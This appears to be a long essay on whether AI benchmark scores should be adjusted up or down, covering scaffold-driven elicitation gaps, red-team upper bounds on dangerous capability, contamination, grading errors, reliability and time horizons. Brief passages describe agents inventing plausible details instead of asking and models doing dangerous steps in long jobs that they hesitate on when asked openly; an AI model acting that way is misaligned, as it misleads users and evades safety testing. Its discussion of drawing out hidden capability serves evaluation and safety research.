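The clearest measurements compare two attempts to get the best performance from the same model on the same tasks. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on part of RE-Bench and the newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. The 0.30 gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the 0.03 gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anyone who used Anthropic's figures to judge how fast the models were improving was therefore relying on a small change in scores that mostly reflected the tester's effort.

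Barnett and Thiergart describe a larger gap on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity test from Meta. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the end of a block of memory. With Project Naptime, a scaffold from Google researchers, the same model scored 71% on a first attempt and 100% with several attempts. If the 5% score had come from 100 unrelated tasks, the upper one-sided 95% Wilson bound would have been about 10%. That sampling margin would have covered about five points of the 66-point gap between the original score and the first-attempt score with Naptime.

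Meta's test could not support its conclusion that GPT-4 Turbo lacked dangerous hacking ability. The conclusion did no harm because it was correct, but the same test would have wrongly suggested that a stronger model lacked the ability too.

Other researchers have measured the gap in training compute, a unit that applies across tests. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute would produce the same improvement as methods applied after training, such as better prompting, tools or fine-tuning. They found that many of these methods were equivalent to using five to twenty times the compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gives the same range in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Compute is a convenient unit because developers already use it in planning, but the same multiple can raise a score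 by many points on one test and almost none on another.

All these gaps come from older models. ARC-AGI-3 gives some evidence against Barnett and Thiergart's suggestion that later models, trained to act as agents, might rely less on scaffolds. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with the adapted one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score of any model, 81.2%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists its best score as 97.7%.

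| Model | Standard scaffold | Best listed score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

With the standard scaffold, these models are 31 points apart. Their best scores are within three points of each other, and Claude Fable 5.2 loses its lead. The scores converge partly because none can pass 100%, and a harder test might still separate the models. Even so, adding a flat 30 points to each standard score would have been right for GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly double the right amount for Claude Fable 5.2, and far too little for Gemini 4 Argon.

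The gap can also keep growing after one team thinks it has closed the gap. With OpenAI's two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues then got 95.35% from the same model with a scaffold called Schema (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In Schema, the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what happens, and uses it to plan its moves. When a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, so some of the gain came from extra attempts, which an attacker would also make.

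These examples show that the gap can be enormous, but they don't establish its usual size. People tend to publish striking results, and a team that spends a month on a better scaffold and gains one point may never write it up. ARC-AGI-3 also depends heavily on memory over a long game, and its standard scaffold restricts that memory. A multiple-choice biology test would probably show a much smaller gap.

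### What an attacker draws out and what new inputs unlock

An evaluator who wants an upper bound on a model's capability instead of a lower bound needs to know what that bound is supposed to hold against. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, distinguishes two cases.

*Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that a human adversary could get from a model by prompting it, building a scaffold or training it further. The evaluator hires a red team to play the attackers and treats its best result as an upper bound on what real attackers could achieve. The bound holds if the red team is at least as capable as the real attackers, which the evaluator can support by comparing the two groups' labour and skills. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists likely to act alone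 with a given model.

*Generalization-bounding elicitation* concerns the risk that, even without an attacker, inputs in ordinary use may differ from those on the test and unlock behaviour that the test never showed. For example, a helpful-only model might hesitate when a test question is openly about something dangerous, but readily perform the same steps when they come up in the middle of a long engineering job. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from material in its context. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task in testing might pick up the missing skill during a longer piece of work.

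Red teaming is unreliable here because a red team can only try the inputs it thinks of. Redwood suggests that the evaluator build a stand-in that behaves at least as dangerously as the real model might in use. Evaluators usually do this by training a copy of the model on the dangerous task and using the copy's score as an upper bound.

A regulator may need both bounds, because one can be low when the other is high. A red team of experts might show that no amateur could use a model to attack a power grid, even though the model could cause the same damage if it ran unsupervised inside a utility company. The reverse can happen if a model is harmless in ordinary use but an attacker can train it to be dangerous.

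### How the UK AI Security Institute elicits capability

AISI does elicitation research in all its major risk areas, including cyber attacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. It mostly uses familiar techniques. Its researchers prompt a model to plan or to split a task into parts, and give it tools such as a command line or internet access. They also generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of a model criticise each other's work.

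AISI found the results hard to accumulate because methods varied between teams and often failed to transfer from one model or task to another. Its Science of Evaluations team therefore spent two months writing a common protocol. Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline for comparison, decide how to analyse the results and run a pilot study. During the experiment, they look for glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and work through prompting techniques that might improve its performance.

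The protocol also tells researchers to avoid data leakage, since a score inflated by tuning on the test's own tasks would no longer be a lower bound on the model's capability. Researchers also report failed attempts, which spares colleagues from repeating them. Over time, these reports should give AISI a less selective record of how much elicitation usually adds than published successes do.

AISI connects each experiment to particular kinds of attacker, who differ in their skill at eliciting a model, their knowledge of the subject and how much computing power they can afford. An attacker without biological training may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, which removes most of the benefit of generating twenty. A multi-agent system may cost more than a small group can afford. The same model can therefore have several values of $S^*(b)$, one for each kind of attacker, and a regulator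 can compare each value with the threshold.

AISI thinks elicitation might also help with forecasting, since today's model with an elaborate scaffold may perform about as well as the next model with a simple one. Results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this idea. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with the Schema scaffold, and in September GPT-6 Astra passed 96% on a semi-private set with a general-purpose scaffold and no reasoning. The match is only rough because the test sets differ.

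### Three ways to set an upward margin

Even after an evaluator has done all this, someone might still get a higher score. There are three main ways to estimate how much higher.

**Extrapolating from effort.** The evaluator tests the model at several levels of effort, fits a curve and uses it to estimate the score at the attacker's level of effort. Scores often flatten as effort rises, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as the typical pattern when models get more time to think. An evaluator may therefore mistake the flat part for the model's limit.

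GPT-6 Astra's scores with the standard scaffold make a good test of the method. The last three steps up in effort added 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points. If every further step added the same fraction $r$ of the one before, with $r = 3.4/4.5 \approx 0.76$, the curve would level off at

$$62.7 + 3.4\,(r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots) = 62.7 + \frac{3.4\,r}{1-r} \approx 73$$

An upward margin of about ten points looks cautious. The model scored 99.9% with the adapted scaffold.

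Even if one accepts the method, the estimate is fragile. An evaluator who had stopped one level earlier would have used $r = 4.5/16.2$ and predicted a ceiling of 61%, which the score at the next level exceeded. The choice of unit also matters. From medium effort upward, total cost fell with each level, from about $48,000 to $26,000, so a curve of score against cost would show scores falling as spending rose.

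Extrapolation assumes that the attacker will use the evaluator's scaffold with more compute, so it fails once someone changes the scaffold.

**Borrowing the gain from earlier models.** Here the evaluator looks at how much later methods added to an older model's original score, and expects the new model to gain similarly. Adding the same number of points doesn't work near the top of the scale. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from the adapted scaffold, and adding 37 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% gives 107%. It makes more sense to carry over the share of the remaining shortfall that the method removed:

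$$k = \frac{S_{\text{later}} - S_{\text{first}}}{100 - S_{\text{first}}}$$

The prediction depends heavily on which earlier gain the evaluator uses. OpenAI's two settings removed 29% of the shortfall of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same reduction would raise GPT-6 Astra's standard score from 62.7% to 73.5%, which is as far off as the extrapolated curve. Schema removed 95% of GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall, and that reduction would raise Astra's score to 98%, close to the true result. The match may be partly luck, because Schema and the adapted scaffold are quite different software. But it suggests that an evaluator guarding against a danger should use the largest gain on record for similar tasks, rather than the gain from the most similar method.

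An evaluator can also borrow an adjustment from Davidson and colleagues, who express gains as multiples of training compute. If scores on the laboratory test from the earlier example rise by eight points for every tenfold increase in training compute, a gain worth five times the compute adds $8 \times \log_{10} 5 = 5.6$ points and one worth twenty times adds 10.4. The regulator's 78% then becomes 83.6% to 88.4%, before any margin for sampling noise, and crosses the 80% threshold in both cases.

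Borrowing a margin from older models assumes that new models gain about as much from better methods as the old ones did. If developers now build the methods that helped older models into their new ones, adding the margin will count the same gain twice. If newer models make better use of a scaffold, as GPT-6 Astra did with the two settings, the margin will be too small.

**Testing a model trained to have the ability.** The evaluator fine-tunes a copy of the model on tasks similar to the dangerous one, then tests the copy on tasks it hasn't seen. If the copy still does badly, attackers or unfamiliar inputs probably won't elicit much better performance from the original model. Unlike the other two methods, this one tries to produce the higher score instead of estimating it.

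Redwood Research gives three conditions for this training to work. First, the training tasks must share whatever is holding the model back on the test tasks. If a developer trains on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests on the other five, the training does not address a problem that affects only one of the test tasks. Second, the training must reward better performance, so the people who write the examples or grade the answers have to recognise good work. Third, it must succeed with the examples available, which may be only a handful if experts must write each one by hand.

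The second condition will be the hardest to meet for stronger models. Barnett and Thiergart point out that people can supply training data on known kinds of security flaws, but not on kinds that only the model could find. Reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's successful attempts, can discover strategies that no human would demonstrate, but it may miss the best one when there are very many to search.

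Evaluators can check the fine-tuning on a model whose ability they already know. They suppress the ability, apply the fine-tuning and see whether the score returns to its old level. Success with several kinds of suppression would be good evidence that the fine-tuning works, though it might work differently on low scores that arise naturally, and nobody can run the check for an ability that no model has yet shown. Redwood accepts that the fine-tuning needn't recover all of an ability, provided evaluators keep a safety margin for the rest.

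The fine-tuned copy's score can also be too high, because training may teach the model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. Even a weak model can learn a narrow trick from a few hundred examples. The score then overstates the danger from an attacker who can only type prompts into a website. This hardly matters if the attacker can fine-tune the model, since they could teach it the same trick.

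### How much effort to assume

Critics of upward adjustment object that $S^*(b)$ has no obvious limit, because someone with enough money could keep training a model until it was effectively a new one. A regulator who insisted on the best possible elicitation would have to treat every model as dangerous, so the test would no longer affect the decision.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by fixing $b$ and a date. A regulator might ask what a group with a million dollars and a few good engineers could get from the model before the next test. That question has an answer, even if nobody knows it exactly, and evaluators can later compare their estimates with what people achieved. Redwood similarly recommends testing the model under present conditions and repeating the test as scaffolds and training methods improve, so that each margin only has to cover the time until the next test.

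Barnett and Thiergart would say that even this bound is uncertain, because someone may find a much better method next week. They are right that it can't be a guarantee, but regulators rarely have guarantees, and they can act on a probability if the evaluator reports its uncertainty honestly. After ARC-AGI-3, an honest range for a new agent test with a plain scaffold might have to extend most of the way to 100%. A range that wide is still informative, because it means that the test gives almost no assurance and that somebody should try a better scaffold before the regulator relies on the result.

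The opposite complaint is that many attackers have less skill and money than the tester. A government institute with specialist staff may get far more from a model than a lone criminal would. The institute's score is then already above $S^*(b)$ for that criminal, and raising it further adds no protection against them. This is a fair objection to a fixed upward margin. If the red team is stronger than every attacker the regulator has in mind, the right margin for elicitation is zero, and the regulator needs only a margin for sampling noise.

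Better results do not always take more money or skill, however. The adapted scaffold that took GPT-6 Astra to 99.9% cost about $19,000 to run, while the standard run that reached 62.7% cost $26,000. OpenAI's two settings were the ones it already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so ordinary customers had better elicitation by default than the official test did. Attackers can also wait for a research group to publish a scaffold, which an amateur can then use without being able to write it. The red team can use the published scaffold too, but it has to test again to do so.

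States are a harder case, because evaluators may not match their resources and can't easily find out what those resources are. Barnett and Thiergart expect states to take little interest in models weaker than their own experts, unless a model lets them do something cheaply on a huge scale. States' interest will grow as models pass human ability, which is also when evaluators will find it hardest to tell how much capability their tests miss.

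Evaluators have some advantages over outsiders, since they can use versions without safety training and can fine-tune the model. They keep those advantages only while the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, secure. If the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, attackers can do everything the evaluators did and continue for years, and the developer can't withdraw the model if a later test gives a worse result. For an open-weight model, the margin the evaluator sets before release therefore has to cover methods nobody has invented yet.

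## The view that tests flatter models and scores should be adjusted downward

People who buy AI systems, deploy them or forecast their effects usually complain that models do well on tests and then disappoint on the job. They treat a score as an upper limit on how well the model will perform in practice, and lower it before relying on it. A company that lets a model issue refunds needs almost every refund to be right, whereas an attacker may need only one success in fifty.

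Leaked questions, lenient graders and selective reporting can make a score overstate how well a model does, even on tasks exactly like those in the test. An accurate score can still overstate how well the model would do on real work, because benchmark tasks are usually tidier than real ones.

### Leaked questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post benchmark questions, answer keys and discussions of both. A model that has seen an answer may repeat it without being able to work it out. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on AI agents, lists contamination and leaked solutions among the reasons to doubt that benchmark scores measure ability. Leaked solutions are a particular risk in tests that reuse old bugs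 from public software projects, since the fixes are often online too.

If a share $c$ of the questions leaked and the model gets all of those right, the observed score $S$ and the true score $\theta$ are related by

$$S = c + (1-c)\,\theta \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \frac{S-c}{1-c}$$

If a model scored 78%, its true score would be 75.6% if 10% of the questions had leaked, and 68.6% if 30% had. Outsiders rarely know $c$, so the formula is more useful for estimating how much leaks could inflate a score than for correcting it.

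A more direct method is to test the model on questions that can't have been in its training data, because they are new or the evaluator kept them private. Suppose the model that scored 78% on 200 public questions scores 72% on 200 fresh ones. The 95% interval for the six-point drop runs from about −2.5 to 14.5 points, so chance could explain all of it. A buyer of this model can use the 72% and hardly needs to know the size of the drop. The drop matters more to someone who wants to correct other models' scores, which is risky anyway because their developers may have trained on different data.

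Fresh questions may also be harder. An evaluator can check by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before either set existed. If the older model scores four points lower on the fresh set, difficulty probably accounts for about four of the six points and leaks for the other two.

The correction can be small. On the benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), scores on public and held-out tasks differed by only 2.7 points on average across 24 entries, and the rankings were almost the same. Taking ten points off every public score would have made those scores less accurate. However, the public tasks were new, and the gap could widen as they spread. NIST's 2026 testing programme also uses withheld data as a safeguard.

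### Graders that accept wrong work

Many tests of coding agents grade the work with automatic checks. Code can pass these checks and still break something they don't cover, or be too untidy for any project to accept. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the results of automatic checks with human judgments. METR asked an agent to resolve real issues in software repositories without showing it the checks. People then read one attempt per task and judged whether the project could merge the code without substantial extra work.

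The same idea works for other scores. Suppose someone re-examines 50 of the 156 answers that the grader accepted on the 200-question test and finds that six (12%) are wrong. Applying that rate to all 156 lowers the score from 78% to 68.6%. Because the correction rests on only 50 answers, the standard error rises from 2.9 points to about 4.4. The buyer's one-sided lower bound drops from 73.2% to about 61%. The rejected answers need the same check, since a grader can also reject correct ones.

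Lenient grading inflates the scores of weak models most. If a grader accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, a model with a true score of 70% gets 76%, while a model with a true score of 10% gets 28%. A flat deduction, such as the average error of 12 points, would leave the first score too low and the second too high.

Grading errors can also make models look worse than they are. Researchers at Princeton University found faulty answer keys in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that solved a task and was confident it had done so could be marked wrong and look overconfident. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that after the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

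### Reporting the best of many runs

A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score will usually publish a score inflated by luck. Suppose 20 versions all have a true score of 78% on the 200-question test. If the errors in their scores were unrelated, the best score would be about 5.5 points too high on average, enough to clear the buyer's 80% threshold.

Versions that answer the same questions share some of their random error, and the shared part can't change how they rank. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best version would score about 3.9 points too high, which is still enough to pass the threshold.

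Choosing among reruns of a single version has a smaller effect. Scores for the coding agent DeepSWE-preview varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so its score would rise by about 2.3 points if its developer reported the best of ten runs.

Readers seldom know how many versions or runs a developer tried, so they can't calculate how much to deduct from the score. This deduction is unnecessary if an independent tester runs the chosen version once on new questions, because the luck that helped it get chosen doesn't carry over to the new score.

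A score that openly counts the best of several attempts at each task helps a buyer only if a person or program can tell which attempt succeeded. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which sampling more attempts did not reliably improve performance, partly because the agents couldn't reliably identify which attempt had solved the task.

### Tasks tidier than real work

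Benchmark builders prefer tasks with complete instructions and results that a program can check, but people at work often leave out details, change their minds or ask for something that only an expert can judge. In one study in the same review, agents given requests with required details missing tended to make up plausible values instead of asking. In another, web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks fell below 10% when the same tasks came up within a long history of earlier activity.

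Those studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but judgement is still a weak point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A buyer who wants a model to write code to a clear specification might deduct only a little from its coding score for untidy code, while one who wants it to choose research projects should give that score very little weight.

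### Reliability across repeated tries

A company that automates a job needs the model to succeed again and again. If a model solves a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds five times running is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

To succeed five times running with a probability of 90%, it would need a success rate of 97.9% on each attempt.

An average of 90% across many tasks is harder to interpret. If the model has a 90% chance on every task, it will solve 59% of the tasks five times running. If it always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, that figure will be 90%. Most agents fall between these two cases. DeepSWE-preview, for example, solved 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts, far more than the roughly 0.5% expected from a uniform 34.4% chance on every task.

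Two models can have the same average score even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails at random. A buyer should prefer the first, because staff can learn not to give it those tasks. This is a main point of Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, who tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They measured whether an agent behaves consistently, still works under changed conditions, can predict when it is likely to fail and avoids severe errors.

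The same agent often got different results under identical conditions, and rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make it fail. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers conclude that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. They call their findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks, and leading models have improved a great deal since then.

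*SO-Arena* (2026) also found that a model can rank high on reliability but lower on accuracy. It scored 18 models on performance and on reliability, which included whether a model kept its answer when the options appeared in a different order. The two most reliable models ranked eighth and sixth in performance.

Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of questions that people find easy. The top five scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A buyer who took 97% as a measure of dependability would be wrong about roughly one question in nine. The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the drop may be smaller on ordinary work.

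### What OpenAI found in its own work

A company can also look at how often models finish the work its staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it was 35%, up from 13%.

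Coding agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Both the task lengths and the success rates are estimates, because nobody timed a person doing each task and OpenAI used AI to judge success. In its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. If a fifth of the tasks were left out as uncertain and 46% of the rest succeeded, the success rate across all the tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

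Requiring the agent to work without human intervention also lowers the figures. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so counting only unaided successes would have more than halved the success rate on those tasks. A buyer whose staff can supervise the agent should therefore make a smaller deduction than one who wants it to work alone.

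The overall success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If they gave agents only the two kinds of work above, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from half to three quarters would raise the rate from 52% to 65.5%, even if the agents were no better at either kind. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices about delegation could explain part of the rise since March.

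As agents improve, researchers may also give them more ambitious tasks, which lowers the success rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding tool Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

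One way to avoid the problem is to give everyone the same task. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to spend eight hours speeding up a training script with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Since nobody chose the task to suit the model, choices about delegation can't explain the gain. The result covers only one task, though, and measures people working with a model rather than a model working alone.

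### Naam's much larger correction

The writer Ramez Naam thinks readers should discount benchmark results far more heavily. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% time horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, with those from work inside OpenAI and Google. An 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 80% of the time.

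For the same models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam's benchmark estimate for the best model available on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Naam attributes much of the gap to the tidiness of benchmark tasks and argues that the gap is growing.

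OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. The usual model of time horizons assumes that

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, and $a$ and $b$ come from the data. Placing the two bands at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
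| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16-minute figure is close to Naam's for OpenAI. The 80% horizon also barely grew, which fits Naam's claim that real work is falling behind the benchmarks. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, doubling about every five months. On benchmark tasks, METR's original 2025 study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its November 2026 update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Whether real work is falling far behind therefore depends largely on the success rate one chooses. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they lie well outside the two bands.

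Naam's essay lists three objections. The most serious is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, for example because the agent lacks access to a system it needs. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% success at any length. If 15% are impossible, success on the remaining tasks is higher than the raw figures, the October horizon at 80% rises from 16 minutes to 34, and Naam's ratio of 33 shrinks to about 16. If 30% are impossible, the horizon rises to 78 minutes and the ratio shrinks to about 7. The objection fits the pattern in the table, since OpenAI's horizon at 80% would look low and grow slowly if many tasks were impossible. But a buyer's own staff will also delegate some impossible tasks, so the objection doesn't fully justify relying on the benchmark figure.

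Another objection is that ECI may be the wrong measure. METR's direct tests suggest that Naam's conversion is too generous. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. Naam's estimate is about the same at 80% success, where the horizon should be much shorter. Comparing METR's 27 hours with the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table avoids the conversion and gives a ratio of about 12. Even that ratio may be partly due to comparing the best public model with OpenAI's mix of models.

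The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. This could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models only with each other.

Two statistical studies of METR's data are also relevant to the size of the ratio. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. If that also holds for OpenAI's work, a small change in success rates could raise its internal horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio from 33 to 13. Errors in the human times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a large systematic error in those times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,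 so the ratio could be anywhere from 14 to 76.

Benchmarks and internal estimates may also measure human time differently. An employee who knows the code may need an hour for a job that would take an outsider a day. If benchmark times come from outsiders and internal estimates assume an employee, the same job will look much longer on the benchmark. These points still leave a substantial gap between benchmarks and work, but they don't support dividing every benchmark horizon by 33.

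### Whether forecasters should discount too

Forecasters who expect less from AI than benchmarks suggest have often been wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at 50% success would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* calls the habit of underestimating AI progress "exponential blindness".

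Sceptics reply that these forecasts concern the wrong quantity. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. Both sides can be right, because a benchmark can overstate what models do at work and still show correctly how fast they are improving. If horizons double every four months, and horizons on real work are shorter than benchmark horizons by a constant factor of 33, they will reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. If the factor is 12, they will take about 14 months. A forecaster who adjusts the current level downward should therefore move the predicted dates later, but needs separate evidence to predict slower growth.

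### Correcting a score with the buyer's own work

A buyer can test the model on the buyer's own work instead of borrowing a ratio from OpenAI or Naam. It can draw 60 recent jobs at random from its records, give them to the model and ask the staff who normally do the work to judge the results. Random selection matters because staff who pick the jobs may choose ones that suit the model. If 39 of the 60 results are acceptable, the estimate for that work is 65%, with a one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound of about 54%.

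That estimate already includes the effects of untidy tasks, and neither leaked benchmark answers nor a lenient benchmark grader can inflate it. A buyer who subtracted more points for either of those benchmark problems would be correcting for it twice.

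## The view that the target must be defined before any adjustment

A buyer who tests a model on 60 of its own jobs knows that the result estimates how often its staff would accept the model's work on such jobs. Most published scores have a vaguer target, such as reasoning or coding ability. Some researchers argue that nobody can correct such a score without first defining what it estimates, because a score can only be too high or too low relative to the quantity it is meant to estimate.

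Suppose the model that scored 78% on 200 laboratory questions was marked wrong on 12 of them only because it wrote the correct answer in the wrong format. If the target is knowledge of laboratory work, those 12 are grading errors and the score should rise to 84%. If the buyer's software has to read the answers and can't handle the wrong format, they are real failures and the score should stay at 78%. Asking more questions wouldn't settle which score to use.

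### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and many AI benchmarks have the same difficulty. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half of the 445 offered any evidence of construct validity. These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately.

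The AIME mathematics competition shows why the definition matters. Candidates can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that results on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers. An AIME score needs no correction for this if the target is competition mathematics, but it is probably too high if the target is engineering calculations. The size of that error can't be estimated from the test itself.

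### Every score assumes a theory of ability

Jo and Wilson make this argument most fully in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025), which they later revised as a position paper. They point out that even a simple percentage relies on a theory of ability. Averaging the answers treats each one as true ability plus a random error that will cancel out, which is a common assumption about people taking exams. But a language model's errors also depend on the wording, and errors from wording won't cancel if the test words each question only one way.

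If wording is the only source of systematic shifts, Jo and Wilson's equation for the result on question *i* reduces to

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i$$

If a model is tested with only one wording, we can't separate its ability, $\theta_i$, from the shift due to the wording, $s(x_i)$. For any number $c$, an ability of $\theta_i + c$ and a shift of $s(x_i) - c$ predict exactly the same answers. A score of 78% could come from a model with an ability of 70% and wording that raises its score by 8 points, or from a model with an ability of 86% and wording that lowers it by 8. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether to adjust the score down or up.

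Jo and Wilson propose defining ability as average performance over all the natural ways to ask a question, which evaluators can estimate by rewording each question many times. They tested this on seven small open models and eight tasks, with 20 rewordings per question. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the rewordings, by up to 15 points. The direction of the difference varied. On a rhyming task, the original wording made one Llama model look worse but a Qwen model and a Gemma model look better, so no flat correction for wording would have worked for all three.

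Some rankings also changed. In a task about causes and intentions, the smaller of two Qwen models outscored the larger on the original questions, as did the smaller of two Gemma models. Rewording the questions reversed both rankings.

The shifts were smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, reaching about 8 points on a film-recommendation task and somewhat more on GPQA. Jo and Wilson call this an initial probe, and both models are well behind today's best. Newer models may be steadier, but Kelly and colleagues found that leading models' scores fell from about 97% to 86% when they had to be consistently right, which suggests that some of the problem remains.

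A larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), gave 34 models five rewordings of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Scores fell significantly, while rankings stayed relatively stable. Scores may have fallen because the models had learned the original wording in training, or because the rewordings, which GPT-4o mini wrote, were slightly less clear. The models' average scores on the original questions ran from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%, and rewording is unlikely to reorder models that far apart. That makes the stable rankings less reassuring to buyers, who usually choose between models as close as the top five, which were within four points of each other.

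In the revised paper, Jo and Wilson no longer present the average score across rewordings as the model's true ability, which they call unknowable. They use rewording to check whether a conclusion still holds when the wording changes. This is easier to defend, because the right set of wordings depends on the decision being made.

A buyer whose staff will all use one fixed prompt needs to know how the model performs with that prompt, and shouldn't correct for wording. A regulator worried about attackers needs to know how the model performs with the best wording the attackers could find.

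Rewording questions doesn't establish construct validity either, as Jo and Wilson accept. Multiple-choice questions still test only the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, however many versions there are.

### When losses of validity multiply

Tests of agents give errors more places to enter. Someone has to produce the tasks, a language model may play the customer, and a grader has to judge the result. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that

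$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

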